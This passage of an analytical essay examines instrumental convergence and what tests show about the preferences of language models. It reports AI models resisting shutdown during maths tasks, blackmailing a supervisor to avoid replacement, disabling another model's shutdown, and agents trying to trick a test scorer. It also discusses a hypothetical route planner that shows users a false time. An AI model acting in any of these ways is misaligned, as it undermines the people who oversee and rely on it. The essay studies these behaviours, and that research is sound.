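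| Permuted interiority | interiority holds once we rename the outcomes | more likely to choose A than B |

Inclusion makes agents more likely to choose A than B. A is never worse than B, because it offers everything B does. Some agents like the extra lottery in A best, so they choose A. The rest are indifferent and pick at random. Interiority makes the choice of A certain because, whatever the best lottery in B is, A offers a variation that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

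Real choices hardly ever fit these two notions, because almost every action closes off an option that another action would have left open. Renaming lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the results are weaker.

Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, both with a 1/6 chance of Z. The first gives a 1/3 chance of X and a 1/2 chance of Y, and the second gives a 1/6 chance of X and a 2/3 chance of Y. Going down therefore offers a copy of the lottery from going up, with X and Y swapped, and one more lottery. But agents who prefer X to Y go up and agents who prefer Y to X go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

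Tarsney uses inclusion to support part of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, namely whatever happens without it. A living agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much as death. He admits that this is an idealisation, and it fails for an agent that wants to be off, because for that agent doing nothing while switched on isn't the same outcome as being off.

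He then proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. In an example with ten possible outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, and the other nine split the remaining 75% equally.

- An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one outcome a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 in A and about 0.92 in B.
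- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other nine 0. Its expected utility is about 0.11 in A and 0.25 in B.

Whether A or B gives more useful power depends on which kind of agent we have, and that is a fact about its goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would get a utility of 1 from it, and no expected utility maximiser could do better. Since small changes in probability make only small changes in expected utility, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it might accept large sacrifices and risks, unless it expects to do very well anyway. If future AI systems have many rivals, and none has a realistic chance of getting close to this much power, the theorems are much less useful for predicting what they will do.

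Even here, the claim doesn't hold for every agent. Tarsney's agents care about outcomes and not about their own actions, but he notes that an agent could be deeply averse to seeking power and might turn it down regardless of the outcome. Power also needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

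### From useful to pursued

Thorstad, like Gallow, thinks Bostrom's statement runs separate claims together. Thorstad distinguishes three:

1. Having certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

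Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So claim 2 doesn't follow from claim 1. Claim 3 doesn't follow from claim 2 either, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

The planner has no such scruples, but seizing resources still has drawbacks for it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a war over a rival's steelworks might use up more steel than it gains. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say how small the drawbacks would be, even for a superintelligent machine, without knowing what it wants.

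Thorstad thinks anyone defending claim 3 has to show that AI systems will care far too little about people losing control, or will care about something else enough to outweigh it. Showing that an AI's goals will be slightly wrong isn't enough. For example, an AI that puts a little too much value on people drinking green tea has the wrong goals, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone for that reason.

Sharadin raises a problem for claim 1. To say that resources are useful for a goal, we need to know what it takes for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action must make success more likely, but that depends on what we compare it with. He imagines an academic who has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes now and then, and 0.1% if he never publishes. Since he will almost certainly publish regularly, his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing now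 and then promotes his goal if we compare it with never publishing, but not if we compare it with his overall chance.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. The claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we say what the agent would do instead. Seizing a power station might help a robot fetch the milk if it would otherwise do nothing, but not if it would otherwise walk to the shop. He argues that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports the alarming version of instrumental convergence.

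Defenders can accept much of this, because expected utility already compares each option with the others. They'd have to show that acquiring resources beats the alternatives in the situations advanced AI systems are likely to face, which doesn't follow from any general truth about means and ends.

### What agents with random wants tend to do

Gallow looks directly at what Sia would choose if her wants were random, and finds three biases.

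- **She favours acts that leave less to chance.** A gamble over many outcomes mixes good and bad, so its expected utility usually lands near the middle. An act with a certain result can be wonderful or terrible. When Sia has three or more options, the more certain ones are therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.
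- **She favours acts that allow more choices later,** as in the game with the prizes.
- **In many decisions, she favours keeping her present desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. There are three possible results, and keeping her desires gives her the better of two of them. If the three utilities come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

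He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. If anything, becoming cleverer leaves more to chance, because Sia can't predict what a cleverer version of herself will do.

A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive, either. Imagine that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. After each round she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, since only one begins with the safe option. If she can commit to a plan in advance, and her wants are random, she will probably play.

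One might object that several of Gallow's results concern one-off choices, whereas agents gather resources to do better later. His sequential examples partly meet this objection, but they are games in which Sia gets more choices just by waiting. In a world where steel and electricity let an agent do many more things, a bias towards having more choices later would often become a bias towards acquiring them. Gallow would answer that we have to look at the particular decision, since he knows of no natural way to say which decisions are likely.

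### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow's analysis gives more support to stable goals than to anything else on Bostrom's list. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall overnight, and she knows this. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The argument is roughly this:

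1. An agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take the means to a goal that it has.
2. On the first day Marian has the goal, and she paints.
3. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So there is no time at which Marian is irrational about means.

A critic in the LessWrong thread *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, where Southan answered objections, rejects step 2. The critic argues that when Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Pressing the button is therefore a means to her goal, and she fails to take it while she still has the goal.

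Southan answers that Marian can take her goal into account and also foresee that she won't have it tomorrow. She will no longer have the goal when the failure happens, so she never fails at a goal she has. He claims only that AI systems would make no mistake about means if they abandoned their goals, not that they will abandon them.

Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent judges the future. Another participant in the thread contrasts agents that judge every future moment by their current goal with agents that judge each moment by whatever goal they will have then. The second kind would want to switch immediately to a very easy goal. A further participant says a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that agents resist changes to their goals if they judge the future by their current ones. Southan says his argument doesn't assume that agents try to be satisfied, and he accepts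 that designers might well build AI systems that judge the future by their current goals.

The critic seems to be right about Marian if she wants a blue wall. The wall will either be blue or not on Wednesday, whatever she wants by then, and her choice on Monday affects which. But if her goal on Monday is only to spend Monday painting, losing that goal overnight doesn't make her any less likely to achieve it. Southan and colleagues are therefore partly right, because we can't tell which kind of goal an agent has just from its being rational about means.

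Some agents should change their goals even when they judge the future by their present ones. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button makes her want to press the left one again. If she protected her goal by never pressing the left button, she would never do the one thing she wants. The LessWrong thread gives a more practical example. If people would switch off a machine once they found out that it wants paperclips above all, then wanting something else might lead to more paperclips.

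### Resources and knowledge

Resources are of little use to an agent whose goal is small and urgent. Gallow supposes that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She doesn't need better technology or a stockpile of atoms, and acquiring them would delay the milk.

However, a modest goal doesn't always limit what an agent will do to achieve it. A machine whose only goal is for exactly one paperclip to exist next year might surround it with guards to raise the odds from 99.9% to 99.99%. If its only goal were instead to have made one paperclip by noon, it would have no reason to guard anything after noon.

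An agent may also care too little about the future to invest in it. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day with its present tools, or spend one day building better tools and then make 20 a day forever. If it values each day's paperclips at γ times the previous day's, starting at once is worth 10/(1 − γ), and building first is worth 20γ/(1 − γ). Building is better only if γ is more than 0.5, so a machine that cares less than half as much about tomorrow as about today will never build the tools, even though it wants only paperclips.

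Information is more plausibly useful to every agent, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney points out that an agent with the information can still get any lottery it could have got without it, by acting as it would have acted anyway. This is close to an old theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. So the traffic report couldn't hurt even Carl, who hoped to miss his flight.

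But information usually takes time to collect and think about, and sometimes an agent prefers not to know. Someone halfway through a detective novel doesn't want to hear who did it, and once she has heard, she can't get her enjoyment back by ignoring the answer.

Gallow describes a case in which Sia, who cares only about paperclips, would give some up to stay ignorant. In this case, she always chooses whatever she'd be happiest to learn she had chosen. Yesterday, someone who predicts her perfectly gave her 100 paperclips if he foresaw that she would hand one over today, and otherwise gave her nothing. Before deciding whether to hand one over, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing his prediction.

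1. If she hears the prediction, she will keep the paperclip, since keeping it leaves her one better off whatever he predicted. He will have foreseen this, so she ends up with nothing.
2. If she doesn't hear it, handing over the paperclip is good news, because it means she already has the 100. So she hands it over.
3. Staying ignorant therefore leaves her with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips, which is better than none.

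The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the argument about ignoring information relies on Sia being unable to control what she will do once she has the information. If she could bind herself to hand over the paperclip whatever she heard, listening to the prediction wouldn't hurt her, and she could end up with 99.

### The conditions that make these means useful

Some means are useful to every agent, but only trivially. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it, so any agent with a goal has reason to press it. Likewise, if "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful to everyone. Gallow compares this to saying that free birthday candles are never a bad thing to have, which doesn't imply that AI systems will hoard them.

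For survival, resources and stable goals to be useful in a more interesting way, an agent generally has to meet three conditions.

**The agent's goals are about the future.** It has to care how things turn out after it acts, and to judge those outcomes by its current goals. An agent whose only goal is never to tell a lie can let people switch it off, since it can't lie while it is off. But if it wanted there to be as few lies as possible in the world, it would have a reason to stay on so that it could prevent future lies.

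**The agent has a long horizon.** The longer an agent's horizon, the more time there is for tools, knowledge and reserves to make up for the effort and resources used to acquire them. A chess program that plans only to the end of the game has no use for anything that happens afterwards. It might have reason to prevent someone from unplugging it on move 20, if it could represent being unplugged, but it would have no reason to prevent this after checkmate.

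**The agent must be able to affect its own later options.** An agent that can't influence when people switch it off has no reason to plan around being switched off, even if it would prefer to keep running. If it stays on but can't influence what happens next, the counting argument gives it no more reason to stay on than to switch off.

An agent can meet all three conditions and still not want to survive. Suppose a machine wants to be off for as much of the next thousand years as possible. It needs to survive only long enough to reach the switch. But it has reason to prevent anyone from turning it back on, which could take a great deal of planning and material if its owners are determined. So an agent that wants only to be off could still have reason to seek power over people.

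An agent in the strict sense need not meet any of the three conditions. For example, a machine that chooses each output only for its expected effect in the next second is a strict agent, but it would gain little from anything on Bostrom's list.

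## What values trained AI systems turn out to share

Nobody has built the planner, so arguments about it rely on definitions and thought experiments. Language models can be tested, and since 2025 researchers have been asking them what they would choose and observing what they do when someone is about to switch them off. These experiments can't cover every possible agent, but they can show whether some capable systems have consistent preferences and act to keep running. Here, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks that outcome more often, regardless of what happens inside the model.

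### Turning choices into a utility function

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders, because models sometimes favour one letter. The 500 outcomes form nearly 125,000 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

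Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0. The model should pick the horse 76% of the time if both spreads are 1, and 92% of the time if both are 0.5.

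They fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked whether the numbers predicted its other choices. Shah's utility function for a rock couldn't pass a test like this.

Across 18 open-source and five proprietary models, the utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. The value these models gave to a gamble was also closer to its expected utility.

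### Preferences that recur across models

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. Most models clustered on the political left in their preferences over 150 proposals for American policy. When choosing between $1,000 now and more money later, larger models tended to discount the future hyperbolically, as people do, so the discount per month shrank as the delay grew.

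The most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's utilities for saving N people from a given country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b can differ between countries, so comparing the curves gives the number of people from one country that the model values as much as one person from another. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it values people from some countries more than others.

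*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a later study, found that every model it tested was risk averse, which suggests another shared preference. A risk-averse model might, for example, take a guaranteed £45 over a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. This result applies to models that answer in a single token (roughly a word or part of a word) without reasoning first. Their choices also depended on where an option appeared and which other options were offered.

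Models may also favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when models sort good and bad words, they show a consistent and extreme preference for themselves. But if ChatGPT favours ChatGPT and Gemini favours Gemini, they favour different models, and share a preference only in the sense that each favours itself.

### Changing the question

The ranking of countries depends partly on forcing models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which models rated their preference between lives in different countries. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale that let models value the lives equally.

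Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". They treat this as a way of expressing indifference and average over both orders, so a model that always picks "A" counts as split 50–50. This averaging makes the utilities predict choices better. Their method can therefore detect indifference, but a model may still choose a neutral option more often when it's offered one.

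The wording of the question also affects the results. The original question compares, say, saving 600 Christians with saving 500 Muslims, without mentioning what happens to the group that isn't chosen. Someone who reran the experiment with the released code got an exchange rate of about six American lives to one Japanese life for GPT-4o. When the question stated that the other group would die, that rate fell to 1.7 to one, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same in these examples, but the differences were much smaller.

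The original figures can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the two wordings describe different situations, since hearing that some people have been saved isn't the same as choosing who dies. But in that case the figures don't measure how GPT-4o would trade one life against another, and they were alarming because they seemed to.

Other changes had little effect on GPT-4o's rankings or those of its smaller version. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put long software engineering tasks before the questions. So these models' answers are far from random, although they are sensitive to what the question implies about the alternatives.

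### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single ranking is often the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. They tested seven models on 50 items in each of four areas. Two areas were subjective (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit), and two had right answers (the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes).

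Their test is stricter than a check for circular preferences. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every model broke this rule in nearly every area by more than chance would explain. Holding the wording and order of the options fixed didn't remove the problem.

In one case, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These preferences form a circle, like Dan's preferences about drinks.

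The explanation offered by Chawla and colleagues is that a model may combine several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose three friends vote on drinks:

- One ranks them tea, coffee, water.
- Another ranks them coffee, water, tea.
- The last ranks them water, tea, coffee.

The group prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular, like Dan's, even though none of the friends' own preferences are. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree, so their answers may come from something like this group.

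The number of rankings that best explained a model's choices varied by topic. Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car required only one, but its choices about the jokes required about three. Human answers about the car required between two and three. OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations required nearly five, though that figure is uncertain because the method is less reliable with five rankings. These comparisons also suggest that a ranking needn't reflect values, since which city is larger is a matter of fact.

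These results don't rule out everything Mazeika and colleagues assume. In their test, Chawla and colleagues assume that random variation is the same for every item, whereas the earlier model lets some outcomes vary more than others. A single ranking with uneven variation could break the 80% rule, but it could produce the circle about the athlete only through an accident of sampling. The tests also used different questions and mostly different models, and consistency on one set of questions doesn't guarantee consistency on another.

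### Whether models act on their preferences

Answering "A" to a question about kayaks is weak evidence that a model is an agent in the strict sense. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but they were still only saying what they would choose.

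Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model work harder. They first used much the same method to measure the preferences of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so the finding that models have consistent preferences held up.

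Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would pay for some outcome if its work won a competition. The model ranked that outcome highly in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without knowing which version it came from.

The work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better, since a direct appeal for more effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Disbelief in the competition doesn't seem to explain the result either, because when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor mentioned. So what a sponsor would fund could affect the quality of the models' work, but their own rankings made no detectable difference.

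This is good evidence against treating the measured utilities as general motives, but it is less decisive about choices between actions. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. Similarly, a person might recommend her favourite charity to everyone without writing a better essay to raise money for it.

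There is some evidence that the models represent these preferences internally. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utility a model assigned to an outcome from its internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. But this doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide what to do.

### Means, power and changes to values

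Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental values. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings, and assigned a probability to each ending from each starting point. For instance, working hard makes promotion more likely. If a model values hard work only as a means, its utility for working hard should match the average utility of the endings, weighted by probability.

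Larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that models value some things as means to an end. However, people often write approvingly about hard work, so a model could have learned to rank it highly without any link to promotion.

To test for power-seeking, researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of their capability. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although a few capable ones weren't. If capability by itself produced a desire for power over people, one would expect more capable models to be less opposed to coercive power.

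The results on keeping one's values fit the theory better. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed. Larger models rated such futures lower, especially when the original preference was strong. This resembles Gallow's finding that agents with random desires are often biased towards keeping them. But the models were rating descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that present models resist attempts to change their values.

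### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others brought the rate down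 to 2%.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of the instructions and their place in the prompt, which may explain the difference. According to Live Science, the Palisade researchers thought ambiguous instructions couldn't explain all of the resistance.

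Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, think ambiguity explains most of it. In their version of the experiment, a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message appears without earlier warning | 7% |
| Earlier message says the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
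| Earlier message says that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shutdown message appears only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The last row is especially informative because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake should still want to survive after finishing its maths.

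The team doesn't claim that its instructions would work in every situation, and it allows that models might have a mild preference for staying on. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week replication that includes a proposal to test whether resistance returns under the clarified instructions when the stakes are higher or the shutdown works differently.

Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. His second point is right about the results after models were told to comply, but before that, three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

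The DeepMind explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, because a model that stays on to finish its maths is treating survival as a means, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show that the model has a goal of surviving that persists from one task to another. The distinction matters because a clear instruction can override a goal that came from the prompt, but might not override one that came from training.

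### Blackmail, and the protection of other models

The behaviour reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to explain by a conflict between instructions. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

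In a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that in tests of this kind, models from every major provider it tested were willing to do harm in at least some cases. It also says it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

In one variant, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. This looks more like a desire to survive, because the replacement would have carried on the same work. But some models doubted what they had been told about the replacement, and others reasoned that losing them would be bad for the company. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from wanting to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion about the setup. The models have also probably read many stories in which an AI discovers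 both a plan to replace it and a secret about the person responsible, and these stories usually end in blackmail.

Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by Dawn Song's team of researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz on whether models protect each other. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. Google DeepMind researchers had found that self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. Song told Fortune that her prompts didn't stress the goal's importance.

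If this result holds up, the usual argument about survival doesn't explain it well. A model with work to do has reason to stay on, but it's less clear why it needs another model to stay on. Perhaps it expects help later, or has learned from human writing how people treat their friends.

Models also pursue means unrelated to survival. The OpenAI agents involved in hacking the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had spent days trying to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of work with two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR.

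### Why agreement among models proves little

Even if every language model tested did turn out to want to survive, the results would not be 23 or 13 separate confirmations that any capable agent has this value. The models would most likely share it because they were trained on similar text, just as 23 pupils who give the same wrong date for a battle probably used the same textbook.

Language models learn from much of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably why the models' utilities converge. Companies then train them for similar purposes, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, which may explain why the more capable models have a preference against coercive power. Finding the same preference in models from five companies is therefore much weaker evidence that all agents must share it than finding it in five systems trained on different material for different purposes.

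The effect of capability is hard to separate from these influences. Larger models have usually learned from more text, so a preference that grows stronger with size could come from better reasoning or from closer imitation of what people write. Researchers would need equally capable systems with very different training to tell the two apart.

One small experiment shows that further training can change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of an assembly of American citizens simulated by another language model. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, it gave its highest-ranked answer to 30% of open questions, compared with 36.6% before. Because the model was small and the citizens were simulated, we can't conclude from this experiment how far preferences could move.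 But the result suggests that a model's level of intelligence alone doesn't determine its preferences.

Even finding a thousand risk-averse models wouldn't show that every agent must be risk averse, and an exception is easy to build. A short program that calculates each gamble's average payout and picks the highest will always choose a coin toss for £100 over a certain £45.

A clear exception about survival is harder to find among language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro let itself be shut down all 1,000 times when it had clear instructions and apparently believed it would be wiped. That counts against the claim that every capable agent acts to survive whenever it can. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that every such agent gives survival some weight, because Gemini might have valued survival but valued following instructions more.

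## The argument that tools and agents are the same kind of system

A language model that reports an answer when asked to choose between a horse and a kayak can also carry out a list of tasks if someone connects it to other software. One might therefore suspect that tools and agents are one kind of system, which people connect to the world in two ways.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the opposite view in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build AI agents with goals that would be good for people. He thought it had overlooked the safer option of building AI that isn't an agent.

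### Karnofsky's two steps

*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his definition, which describes each kind of system as a program with two steps:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would make some quantity P highest, given a set of data D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show a person what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well | Carry out A |

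In Google Maps, P might be a short driving time, and D the map and the traffic reports. A user who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thinks the program has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no instruction to make P higher. Step 1 calculates what would make P highest, and step 2 displays the result. He admits that someone could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, but Shah's example of the rock shows that someone could do this for anything.

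He thought practically all existing software either worked like this or easily could. For example, IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could have shown a person its candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier in a conversation and emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) includes a sketch of the program. It turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of each possible action, selects the action with the highest utility, and reports that action in its last line.

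### The argument for identity

If only the last line separates a tool from an agent, the distinction looks thin. The case against it goes roughly like this:

1. A tool and an agent run the same search for the action that would make P highest.
2. They differ only in where the result goes. The tool displays it and the agent executes it.
3. A report is also an output that affects the world, because people act on what they read.
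4. So the difference between a tool and an agent is a difference in outputs and settings.
5. Systems that differ only in their inputs, outputs and settings are the same kind of system.
6. So tools and agents are the same kind of system.

Much of this argument, including the idea of swapping "display the plan" for "execute the plan", comes from the 2012 forum thread that tried to avoid the words "tool" and "agent".

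Tallinn had similarly told Karnofsky that someone could attach a trivial "master" program to a system that only makes predictions. The program might repeatedly query the system for which data to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky replied that this would "probably though not definitely" work, since a program that only sends data might achieve less than a well-funded person could. He was more worried about someone using the tool to take over the world.

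Being easy to turn into an agent doesn't make a tool the same kind of system as an agent. Anyone with the key can lock an unlocked door, but whether the door is locked still determines whether someone without the key can get in.

The swap also works only if the program has a plan to display. The reflex taxi, which brakes whenever it sees brake lights, never forms one. If an engineer made it display its output instead of acting on it, it would show only the word "brake". Karnofsky accepts that some designs, such as a copy of a human brain that nobody understands, might not allow a tool version. Turning a tool into an agent that can carry out a long plan usually takes more than changing the last line, because the system has to detect changes, such as a closed road, and plan again.

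Step 3 is true, and it makes nearly every tool an agent in the broad sense, though not every tool an agent in the strict sense. A weather forecast affects how many people carry umbrellas, but the forecaster needn't have chosen the forecast for that effect.

The more serious problem is in step 1. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* points out that the program could predict either what happens if people carry out action A or what happens if the program outputs A. A system that predicts the first isn't running the same search as one that predicts the second.

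### Two ways to score a route

Suppose a program can advise a driver to take route A, which takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes 40. If she rejects the advice, she takes her usual road, which takes 60. She accepts A only half the time, perhaps because it goes through a part of town that looks slow. She accepts B nine times in ten.

A program called Atlas scores the routes. It gives A 30 minutes and B 40, so it reports A. A program called Nudge scores what will happen after each report it could make:

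- Report A: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes
- Report B: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 minutes

So Nudge reports B. Both programs can have the same data, including the driver's record of taking advice, and both display the name of the route with the fewest minutes. Atlas counts the minutes that the route takes, while Nudge counts the minutes that the driver's journey will take if it shows her that route.

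Nudge is more helpful in one way, since it gets her there three minutes sooner on average. But if she asked for the fastest route, she got the wrong answer.

The problem gets worse if the programs can choose what to say about the routes. Suppose the driver would accept A 95% of the time if the screen said it takes only 20 minutes. Her expected journey would then be 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 = 31.5 minutes, which is shorter than with either honest report, so Nudge shows her the false time. Showing a false time wouldn't improve Atlas's result, because the time A takes doesn't depend on what the screen says.

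This helps classify route planners. On a literal reading of the definition, Nudge is an agent, because it picks each report for its expected results, and Atlas is not. Someone who saw only the map, the screen and the words "finds you a quick route" couldn't tell which program she had.

Suppose an engineer replaces "display" with "execute" in Atlas and connects it to a self-driving car. Atlas still estimates 30 minutes for route A, and the car takes A. But this estimate is now also a prediction of what Atlas's own output will lead to, because no driver decides whether to follow the route. Atlas now chooses its outputs by their expected results, even though the engineer hasn't changed the search. The swap was meant to show that nothing important separates tools from agents, but it changes whether the system is an agent in the strict sense.

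The two versions of Atlas may differ in agency only because of what they are connected to, but that doesn't explain the difference between Atlas and Nudge, which are both connected to a screen.

### Plans that people read first

Armstrong (2012) replied to Karnofsky within days in *Tools versus agents*. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and keep everyone young. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would show us both plans and let us pick the cure.

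Armstrong doubts that the list would be so easy to read. A real plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email to a politician, and people would depend on the tool's summary to know where the plan led. So whoever writes the rules for a good summary faces much the same problem as someone writing down an agent's goals. If the rule is that people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that ends with a machine rewiring people's minds until they agree would satisfy it.

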